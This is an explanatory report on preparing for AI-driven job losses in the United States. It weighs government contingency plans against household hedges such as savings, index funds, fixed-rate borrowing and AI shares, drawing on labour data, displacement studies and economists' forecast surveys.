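# Preparing for job losses from advanced AI: public contingency plans and private hedges

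## The risk of job loss from AI and the ways to bear it

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. People have feared it since about the time of the first factories. Pessimists have often been right about particular trades but mostly wrong about the total number of jobs. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of the dispute for the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example of each. Wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread in the early nineteenth century, but by 2018 about six in ten jobs belonged to occupations that had emerged since 1940.

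Worry about job loss has returned because AI systems now handle office work in many occupations at once. Tawil describes a test by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose economists collected work tasks, averaging seven hours each, from 44 occupations. Expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time. Doing a task well still falls short of replacing the person who does it, and nobody knows how many jobs the technology will end, which ones, or when.

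Displacement means losing a job because the employer no longer needs that person's work, not because of the worker's conduct or choice. A worker who fears displacement can save, buy shares or move to an occupation that looks safer. A government can write contingency plans, which are responses it designs, authorises and funds beforehand and uses only if a stated condition is met. Whether the worker's steps or the government's plans do more good depends first on the kind of job loss that occurs.

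### Three outcomes that call for different preparation

The mildest possibility is faster turnover, in which more people lose jobs each year, more people find new ones, and total employment hardly changes. The labour-market analyst Guy Berger expects something like this. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, and equally confident that it will cause large and often unpleasant shifts between industries and roles. Turnover can do great harm without affecting any headline figure. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, cited in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, found that when telephone exchanges were automated, the operators working at the time suffered, while later cohorts went into other professions and did fine. People in the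 operators' position need help finding another job, and perhaps partial compensation if it pays less.

A temporary rise in unemployment is a different problem, because there are too few jobs for the people looking until hiring recovers. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the two problems by unemployment rates of roughly 5 and 10 percent in its *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States. At 10 percent, job searches stretch from months into years. The useful response is to quickly give many people money to live on, and to withdraw it as hiring recovers.

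In the third outcome, hiring does not recover because employers persistently want less human work at wages people can live on. Bridging payments are then not enough. Support has to become permanent, and it cannot be based indefinitely on what someone earned in a lost job. Anthropic adds that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm here, because they tie income more closely to employment when it needs to depend on employment less. The company has an obvious interest in how governments treat its products, but the distinction between temporary and permanent job loss does not depend on trusting it.

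All three can look alike to a planner at the start. The unemployment rate is not a reliable guide, since it counts only people who are looking for work. When people give up looking, they drop out of that count and instead lower the labour force participation rate, the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work.

### AI and employment in late 2026

American figures for November 2026 show no mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. But the labour force shrank by a million over the same year, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, so the number in work can hardly have changed. An economist quoted by Carbonaro attributes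 the weak growth in labour supply to ageing and lower immigration, not AI.

Hiring has slowed. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, and *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that the effects of AI may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. This matters for policy because people who were never hired usually cannot claim benefits meant for those who have lost jobs.

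The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through the payroll records of American firms that use ADP, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent. Firms hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss them at a higher rate. The drop in hiring was largest in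 occupations where people use AI to do a task outright rather than to help with it.

Whether AI caused the decline is disputed. The Argument objects that it began as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before companies had any clear idea how to use it. The payroll data do show that exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and then fell back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the total fall since the mid-2020 peak at about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. About 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 came afterward, and the gap was still widening in 2026, which is hard to explain as a simple return to normal.

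Two other weaknesses seem more serious. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the estimated gap for the most exposed group falls from 18 points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling, may have hurt educated young people, or AI may be replacing precisely the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and the researchers can't tell which from these data. The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points there, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with about 13 points in ADP's payroll sample. The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to estimate a causal effect.

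*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, when many people expected AI to cause one. Unemployment in this group is always higher from June to August, so Fairlie and Wu compared those months with earlier summers, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They still found no spike when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

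These results contradict each other less than they seem to. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, the payroll count of young programmers falls but graduate unemployment doesn't change. The most likely interpretation is that some exposed occupations have become harder to enter, that AI is one of several plausible causes, and that nobody has yet measured how much of the change it explains. So far this looks like the first outcome, if it is an effect of AI at all.

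### What losing a job costs

Even in ordinary times, displaced workers lose far more than the pay they miss while unemployed. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, gave the first convincing measurement of this loss. It used administrative earnings records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to follow workers who had spent at least six years at their firm and left while it was shedding a large part of its workforce. Workers who leave during a mass layoff are unlikely to have lost their jobs because of poor performance. The study compared their earnings with those of similar long-serving workers who stayed in their jobs. About five years after leaving, the displaced workers were still earning about 25 percent less than expected from their former pay. For someone who had earned $50,000, that is a loss of $12,500 a year.

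Losing a job can cost a worker twice as much when unemployment is high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used national Social Security records to follow men who had held their jobs for at least three years before a mass layoff. Those laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent, in present value, of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the next two decades. For those laid off when unemployment was above 8 percent, the loss was 2.8 years of earnings.

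In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attributed 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed, chiefly through new demands for computer and software skills, and combined this with survey data on displaced workers. In their account, displaced workers lack the skills that new openings in their old occupation require, so they move to occupations where their existing skills are still useful but pay less.

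None of these studies is about AI, and the first two cover established workers in mass layoffs, who have more to lose than most. They offer little evidence about a 23-year-old who never gets a first job. Still, they give a sense of the scale of the risk for an established worker, which is mainly many years of lower wages. A few months' savings would replace little of that lost income.

### Hedging, insurance and shocks that hit everyone

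A hedge is an asset or action that a person chooses because it pays off when something else they depend on loses value. An ice cream seller, for example, can also stock umbrellas, which sell on rainy days when ice cream does not. Workers depend on their wages, so a hedge against AI would gain value as AI takes over paid work. The usual suggestion is shares in the companies that profit from this change. Ordinary savings provide a cushion but are not strictly a hedge, since they are worth the same whether or not the worker keeps the job.

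Insurance works by sharing losses. Drivers each pay a premium, and the insurer uses the money to replace the few cars that are stolen. Because most cars aren't stolen, the premiums can cover the losses without anyone needing to own something that gains from theft.

This kind of sharing suits individual risks, which strike some people while sparing others. House fires are the standard example. Suppose 100,000 households each face a 1 percent chance a year of a fire that does $200,000 of damage, and the fires are unrelated. The pool can expect about 1,000 fires a year, or $2,000 per household, and the actual cost will typically differ from that by only about $60 per household. Each household can therefore replace the risk of a ruinous loss with a modest, nearly fixed cost.

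A common shock is a loss that strikes many people at once. If the same 100,000 households all lived in one valley and faced, instead of fires, a 1 percent yearly chance of a flood that ruins every house, the average loss per household would still be $2,000 a year. But in the year of the flood every household would need $200,000, and none could get it from its neighbours. The money would have to come from outside the valley, from reserves the valley had built up in earlier years, or from borrowing against later ones.

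Job loss from AI could be an individual risk or a common shock. Steady turnover, with a few thousand bookkeepers losing their jobs this year and some translators the next, is mostly individual risk. A temporary jump in unemployment across office work is a common shock. So is a lasting fall in the demand for labour, but in that case future wages cannot repay money borrowed to cover the losses.

### The claim for public preparation, and who doubts it

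Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), published in July 2026 by a group of economists and AI researchers, makes a four-sentence case for urgency, with supporting remarks. More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and the number was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories say AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster. They list large-scale displacement among the risks and say economists, policymakers and technology leaders must begin building institutions for this transformation now. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers and an economist on leave at Anthropic, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late."

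The statement drew broad support partly because of what it leaves out. The Decoder, in *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, noted that it contains no specific policies or timelines. It also doesn't compare public preparation with what people can do for themselves. Some signatories have other goals. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, for example, signed in the hope of redirecting AI research towards tools that complement workers, which is a plan to prevent displacement rather than pay for it.

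The claim that governments should prepare because private hedges fall short needs its own argument, and the strongest one runs as follows. Displacement costs an established worker years of earnings, more than most households could set aside. Nobody can say which occupations will disappear, so moving to one that seems safe is a gamble. If many workers lose their jobs at once, private insurers will face all their claims together, while a state can tax those who gained and borrow over decades. Benefit systems and the laws behind them take years to build, so a government that starts when unemployment is already rising will improvise badly. A plan that takes effect only if the losses come costs fairly little if they never do.

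People doubt this for different reasons. Investors such as Marc Andreessen, whom Tawil places among "the excited", expect AI to create more work than it destroys, which would leave little to prepare for. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change over several decades, slow enough for workers and governments to adjust as they go. Economists are divided too. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16, cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five a net loss and three a net gain.

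In reply to the statement, John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution argued that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and that nobody had needed to steer the steam engine. This is a good objection to directing the technology, but a weaker one to benefits that start only when unemployment rises. Governments can design those badly too. The Argument, a magazine, accepts the need for public protection and objects only to programmes specific to AI. A decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever, and a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to the wrong people. The magazine would rather repair unemployment insurance, which helps whoever turns out to need it.

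The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. With a contingency plan, a government tries to avoid this dilemma by deciding early what it will do but delaying the spending. This works only if the government can describe the job losses in advance well enough to recognise them when they begin.

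## How far the disruption can be forecast

To plan for job losses, a government needs a rough idea of how large they could be. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most thorough study so far of what informed people expect. It reports forecasts for the United States from 69 academic economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average.

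The experts are not a representative sample of their professions. The researchers contacted 4,866 people and ended up with 121. Only two of the 69 economists came from their list of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. When the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for who replied, the forecasts for labour force participation became somewhat more extreme.

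### What economists expect in three scenarios

The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of paralegals, clerks and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely AI is used.

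On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The other groups' forecasts were similar, with superforecasters giving the rapid scenario 13 percent, people working in AI companies and AI policy 16 percent, and the public 18 percent.

These probabilities may already be out of date. In February 2026 a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey, and the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The panels had different members, so the gap may not reflect a change of mind. But AI has improved a great deal since then. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, which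 *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). The slow scenario looks less likely now than it did to the survey's respondents.

The table shows the economists' median forecasts. The ranges in brackets run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so a typical economist saw an 80 percent chance that the true figure would fall inside the range. The "Overall" forecasts take all three scenarios into account.

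| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year (%) | 2.4 | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 2.5 (0.4–5.0) | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| Labour force participation (%) | 62.6 | 61.0 (57.3–65.0) | 59.3 (54.7–62.3) | 58.3 (50.0–65.0) | 55.0 (45.5–61.0) |
| Unemployment (%) | 4.0 | 5.0 (3.0–7.8) | 6.0 (3.5–9.9) | 5.0 (2.8–9.8) | 6.0 (3.2–10.7) |

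Most of the expected fall in employment comes from lower labour force participation. In the rapid scenario for 2050, unemployment is only two percentage points higher than today. But if 55 percent of adults are in the labour force and 6 percent of those are unemployed, about 52 in every 100 adults have a job, compared with 60 now.

Some of the fall is due to an ageing population, not AI. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which participation in 2050 is 59.2 percent, or 4.2 points higher. Among the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that gap is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that the two scenarios probably differ in other ways too, so the gap is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

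Forecasters also disagree about the baseline. The US Congressional Budget Office projects labor force participation of about 62.2 percent in 2050, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey it helped run. That is three percentage points higher than the surveyed economists expect even if AI progresses slowly. A budget office could therefore be badly wrong about the size of the workforce without having misjudged AI.

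The economists surveyed expected little economic gain from machines that outperform people at most tasks. In their written explanations, many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, or expected trade wars and an ageing population to cancel some of the gains. The researchers add that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have led people to give forecasts closer to past trends.

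The medians matter less for planning than the ranges around them. In the rapid scenario for 2050, the range for labor force participation runs from 45.5 percent, with tens of millions of people out of the workforce, to 61 percent, barely below today's rate. The full spread is wider, because this range is that of one typical economist and leaves out the differences between economists. When the researchers combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution, about a seventh of the probability lay below 45 percent.

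Models give a similarly wide range. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic's research institute, modeled how different paths of AI progress would affect the economy by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI raises the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point. In their extreme one, it does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, far outside the economists' range. These scenarios are illustrations and don't estimate which path is likely.

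### Why better forecasts of AI would not settle the matter

Two economists can disagree about labor force participation in 2050 because they disagree about AI. For example, one may give the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent. They can also disagree about economics. Both may give that scenario a 14 percent chance, but one may expect it to bring participation of 60 percent and the other 50 percent. Karger and colleagues' results suggest that economists disagree more about the economics than about AI. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, whom they quote as arguing in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

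They first fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts. Then they divided the total variance, a standard measure of spread, into parts:

V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V(E[Y | R])

Y is participation in 2050, R records whether AI progress is rapid, and I is the economist making the forecast. Each economist's uncertainty about a given scenario, E[V(Y | R, I)], makes up 57 percent of the total variance. Disagreement between economists about the same scenario, E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)], makes up 40 percent, and the difference between scenarios, V(E[Y | R]), makes up less than 4 percent. Only 0.2 percent of the total comes from economists disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is.

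One weakness of the method is that each scenario bundles programming, research and robotics. Two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may therefore have different machines in mind, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robots. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, but that probably matters little, since the economists' median forecasts for those two differ by only about two points.

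A planner who knew exactly how capable AI will be in 2030 might still not know how many people will lose their jobs. This is a reason to watch the labour market itself, and it weakens the case for waiting until the technology becomes clearer.

### What exposure scores can and can't tell a worker

A worker needs a narrower forecast than any of these, one that covers a single occupation. Exposure scores, the kind of measure Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to sort occupations, appear to provide one.

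The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), a paper led by researchers at OpenAI. It uses O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Human raters and a language model judged whether access to a language model would cut the time needed for each task by at least half without lowering quality. An occupation's score combines the ratings of its tasks, and one common version gives half weight to tasks that would need extra software built around the model. An occupation with 20 equally important tasks, of which eight qualified directly and four needed extra software, would score (8 + 2) / 20, or 50 percent. By this method, about 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half.

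The scores in this calculation measure whether a tool could save time. They don't predict when any job losses would occur, because that depends on when employers buy the tool, reorganise work around it and trust the results.

Exposure scores don't show whether employment will rise or fall. Suppose a translation firm employs ten people and a new tool halves the time each job takes. If orders stay the same, the firm needs five translators. If lower prices double the orders, it still needs ten, and if they triple, it needs fifteen. The exposure score is the same in all three cases. The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks the tool takes over. Lund and colleagues describe a study of job advertisements in 39 countries that distinguished automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it. Only the kind that lowers it predicted stagnating wages and job losses.

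The measurements are unreliable. Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models and got average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. Frank and colleagues compared scores that researchers had produced over a decade and found that they were weakly, and sometimes negatively, correlated. A worker who checks two of these lists may find the same job near the top of one and much lower on the other.

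Frank and colleagues combined five sets of exposure scores and could explain about 30 percent of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations. Together with the payroll data on young workers, this makes exposure a reasonable guide to where researchers should look for disruption. But economists don't seem to treat it as a forecast. When Karger and colleagues asked economists which of 43 occupational groups would grow by 2030, the economists' answers had almost no correlation with the exposure scores.

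### How earlier predictions turned out

The best-known prediction in this field dates from 2013, a decade before those scores. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing only those where the answer seemed clear, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to other occupations.

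Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could do 47 percent of American jobs, but they said little about which ones employers would cut. *Oops The Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the technology think tank ITIF, unfairly treats the estimate as a prediction that those jobs would disappear, and points out that by 2022 the United States had added 16 million jobs and unemployment was 3.7 percent. Many readers made the same mistake, including some policymakers. An architect of Finland's basic income trial of 2017 and 2018 cited the study, according to the New Statesman. In 2018 the OECD, a research body funded mainly by rich countries, put the share of American jobs at high risk at only 10 percent. Frey still called the original estimate "the most methodologically solid prediction out there" seven years after it appeared.

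Predictions about which jobs would do relatively badly have been more accurate than predictions of total job losses. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covered 21 countries over roughly the 2010s. Employment grew in every country, but by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones. People who stayed in high-risk jobs would usually still have been employed.

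Even that modest guidance can become outdated. Frey and Osborne thought that work requiring creativity, social skill or delicate handling of objects would resist automation, but language models have since become good at writing and conversation. A student who read the study in 2013 and chose commercial writing as a safe, creative career would now be in one of the more exposed occupations. Hinton's advice against radiology was wrong in the opposite direction, because it steered people away from a growing profession.

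Predictions of job loss have mostly been too early, but the losses could still come if the technology eventually arrives. The forecast dates have also begun to move closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two surveys of AI researchers, from 2022 and 2023. Between them, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier, moving to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Changing how the question is worded can shift the answers by ten to 15 years. Such dates are too uncertain a basis for choosing a career or the year to start a benefit programme.

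### Knowing who will lose a job and knowing how many will

A worker who wants to avoid displacement by changing jobs has to guess which occupations will shrink where they live, and when. If they retrain too early, they give up good wages unnecessarily, and if they wait too long, they compete with everyone else who has just lost the same job. A public programme depends less on such forecasts because it can pay whoever turns out to need it.

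Suppose a country has a million workers, spread evenly over 20 occupations, and everyone knows that AI will eliminate one of these occupations but not which. Each worker has a 5 percent risk of losing their job. A worker who retrains for another occupation picked at random pays for the course and still faces the same risk. If the government instead promises $30,000 to everyone who loses a job, it will owe 50,000 people a total of $1.5 billion, whichever occupation disappears. To budget for this, it only needs to forecast how many people will lose their jobs, not which ones.

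Real workers know more than the ones in this example. A bookkeeper can see that the firm has bought new software and hasn't replaced the last two people who left, which no ministry knows. Workers can also save, which doesn't require picking an occupation. Public programmes therefore have the greatest advantage when the losses are unexpected, and a smaller one when people can see them coming and have time to move.

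The advantage also depends on how the government writes the rules. One proposal in the survey would pay 75 percent of former salary for up to 18 months, but only to workers displaced by automation. Officials would have to decide in each case whether automation had caused the job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not establish that with the payroll records of millions of people, so a benefits office is unlikely to establish it from one dismissal letter. Paying anyone who loses a job avoids the problem. Public retraining still involves guesswork, because somebody has to decide what to train people for.

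Geography also limits the advantage. A large country can expect some regions to do well while others suffer, but a city whose main employers are call centres faces much the same risk as a call-centre worker. A local fund there would run out just when people needed it.

### What a government still has to forecast

Even if a government doesn't need to know who will lose their jobs, it still has to estimate the cost of supporting them, and the survey's wide range of forecasts makes that hard. The slow scenario, with participation of 59.2 percent in 2050, can serve as a baseline without large job losses from AI. If the government paid $20,000 a year to each person missing from the workforce relative to that baseline, the median forecast for the rapid scenario would imply about 11 million recipients and a cost of $227 billion a year with today's population. At the bottom of the range, there would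 be 37 million recipients and the cost would be $740 billion. At the top, participation would be higher than in the baseline and the programme would cost nothing. This calculation is crude, since not everyone who leaves the workforce would need or qualify for support, but refining it would still leave a wide range.

How long people stay out of work matters as much as how many lose their jobs. Supporting five million people at $2,000 a month costs $60 billion if they need six months to find work and $240 billion if they need two years. If many of them never find work, the spending continues indefinitely.

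The revenue is uncertain too. Economists expect the rapid scenario to make the American economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be, which would make even $740 billion affordable. They also expect labour's share of output to fall from 55 to 45 percent, so a government that relied on taxing wages would collect less of the gain. Worse, low participation might come with low growth. The survey asked about each outcome separately, so it doesn't show how likely the combination is.

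Governments can cope with bad forecasts by correcting them later. A government can set the rules now and adjust how much it borrows or taxes as claims come in, whereas a worker has to choose a career before knowing how it will turn out and can't easily get the years back. Lund and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to prepare for several scenarios, with clear triggers for each response, instead of relying on one forecast. Funding is much easier to adjust than administrative capacity. If the computers that pay benefits can handle two million claims, the government can't quickly raise that to ten million, so it has to decide the largest number it wants to be ready for while the forecasts are still poor.

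Households face the same uncertainty about duration and have much less room to correct a mistake. Savings that cover six months without work are enough for a five-month job search but fall far short if the search takes two years.

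## What savings and investments can protect a household against

Most advice on preparing financially for AI comes down to four things: holding cash, buying funds that track the whole share market, borrowing for decades at a fixed interest rate, and buying shares in AI companies. They pay off in different futures, and a household has to choose before it knows which one will happen.

If a worker earning $60,000 a year loses the job and spends nine months without pay, the lost wages come to $45,000. If the next job pays 20 percent less, the worker loses another $12,000 a year, or $60,000 over five years. The total loss is $105,000, ignoring taxes and benefits. Nine months is longer than most job searches take in good times, but the pay cut is fairly modest. The Pennsylvania workers whom Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed still had earnings losses of about 25 percent after five years.

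### Cash savings

Cash is available whether AI shares boom or crash, so it is the best protection against a few months without work. It is most useful if AI brings faster job turnover, or a recession that ends within a year or so. It helps less with lower pay in the next job, because few people can save enough to top up their wages for five years. Saving a tenth of their pay, the worker in the example would have needed seven and a half years to cover the $45,000 and seventeen and a half to cover the whole loss.

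If the worker keeps the job, the main cost is inflation. American consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to April 2026, according to American Banker's *Fed survey*. At that rate, $45,000 that earns no interest loses about $1,650 in buying power in a year. Interest from a savings account would make up some of this, but the worker would still miss out on whatever the money might have earned in shares.

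Many households have very little cash. In October 2025, 63 percent of American adults said they would pay an unexpected $400 bill with cash or its equivalent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026). Some of the others may have had the money but preferred to borrow. But among adults with incomes below $50,000, four in ten could not cover $100 from savings alone.

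The median American family had a net worth of $215,900 in 2025, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). That is about twice the loss in the example, but it includes homes and retirement accounts, which are hard to spend during a job search. The overall median also doesn't show that some groups lost wealth. Among the lowest-earning fifth of families, median net worth fell by 6 percent between 2022 and 2025. The youngest families lost wealth too, ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports, and young workers are the group for whom jobs in exposed occupations have become scarcer.

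### Broad share funds

A broad share fund holds shares in hundreds of companies, in proportion to their market value. It does well if AI raises profits across the economy. As Nick Maggiulli explains in Of Dollars And Data's *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World*, such a fund also holds more of the technology giants as they grow, without putting all its money in them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people can do.) If AI falls short of expectations, the fund should fall less than AI shares would.

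However, covering a large loss this way takes a lot of money. If the fund rises by half, the worker needs $210,000 in it to gain $105,000. About 56 percent of American families owned shares in some form in 2025, including through retirement accounts (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*), but most of them own far less than $210,000. For the bottom half, the median holding was $12,600 in 2022 (Beren 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). A 50 percent rise would bring such a family $6,300, or less than six weeks of the example worker's pay.

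A broad fund might also fall just when many people lose their jobs. RBC Wealth Management's *What History Says About AI and Your Portfolio* summarises a scenario from the firm Citrini Research in which this happens. Companies replace employees with AI and profits jump, so share prices rise at first. Then the displaced workers spend less, and companies that sell to consumers suffer. By June 2028 American unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its peak. Citrini says this is a scenario and not a prediction, and the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. If events did follow this order, a fund would be a better hedge for someone laid off during the profit boom, who could sell at a good price, than for someone laid off a year later, after prices had fallen.

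The economist Patrick Adams finds from American tax records that high-income households sell shares during crashes instead of buying them. Their incomes tend to fall along with the market, and although they are wealthy, they have little ready money relative to their incomes. In a Rational Reminder interview, *When Stock Crashes Matter for Long-Term Investors*, Adams questions whether long-term investors can wait for prices to recover, as financial advisers often tell them. If even wealthy households have to sell at low prices, a displaced worker with rent to pay is unlikely to be able to wait.

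Broad funds have also become less diversified because a small number of technology and AI companies drove much of the recent rise in the S&P 500, according to Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026). The post adds that AI affects both the value of people's shares and the value of their skills, and that the two effects may partly offset each other. The shares would then act as a partial hedge, but this isn't guaranteed.

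### Long-term fixed-rate debt

The argument for borrowing as a hedge against job loss is that very rapid growth would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation), because everyone would want money to invest. Someone who had already borrowed at a fixed rate would keep the old, lower rate. *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* treats real interest rates as one of the closest reflections of economic growth.

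Suppose a household borrows $100,000 at 6 percent for 30 years and keeps the money invested. If safe investments later pay 10 percent, it earns $10,000 a year and pays about $6,000 in interest. If the boom never comes and safe investments pay 4 percent, it loses about $2,000 a year. Most people with a mortgage have spent the money on a house, so they can't reinvest it at the higher rate. They benefit only by avoiding the rates that new borrowers pay.

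Taking this loan is better described as a bet on growth than as a hedge against displacement, because debt makes job loss more dangerous. Payments would be about $600 a month, so the worker would owe $5,400 over nine months without income. If AI made goods so cheap that the general price level fell, the debt would also become harder to repay, because wages would fall too while the amount owed stayed the same. Lenders usually want proof of a steady income, so the people most likely to get a cheap long-term loan are those who need protection least.

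### Shares in AI companies

AI shares come closest to a true hedge, because AI companies could profit from doing the work that people used to do. The stake a worker needs depends on how far the shares rise:

stake = loss ÷ (final price ÷ purchase price − 1)

If the shares triple, each dollar gains two, so covering $105,000 takes a stake of $52,500. If they halve instead, the worker loses $26,250.

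| If the shares rise to | Stake needed to gain $105,000 | Loss if they halve instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the purchase price | $210,000 | $105,000 |
| 2 times | $105,000 | $52,500 |
| 3 times | $52,500 | $26,250 |
| 5 times | $26,250 | $13,125 |

If the worker also spent the original investment, $35,000 in shares that triple would be enough, but it would leave no savings. In the worst case, the shares halve and the job disappears anyway, and a worker who invested $52,500 loses $131,250 in total.

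Few families have a stake this large. Only 19 percent held any shares directly in 2025, and Beren reports that their median holding was $30,000, in companies of all kinds. If all $30,000 were in AI shares and those shares tripled, the gain would be $60,000, enough to cover either the example's five years of lower pay or its nine months without work, but not both. Liverance (2026) reports in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* that the richest tenth of Americans own 88 percent of the shares households hold outside retirement accounts.

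The hedge can fail if share prices fall shortly before someone loses their job. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, stood at 28,186 on 2 November 2026, according to the market figures on the page of *The Most Shocking Line in the Fed's New Wealth Report* (FitzGerald, 2026). Later that month it was at 25,680, 9 percent lower. Someone who put $52,500 into a fund tracking the index at the start of the month and lost their job near the end of it would have had about $47,800 left.

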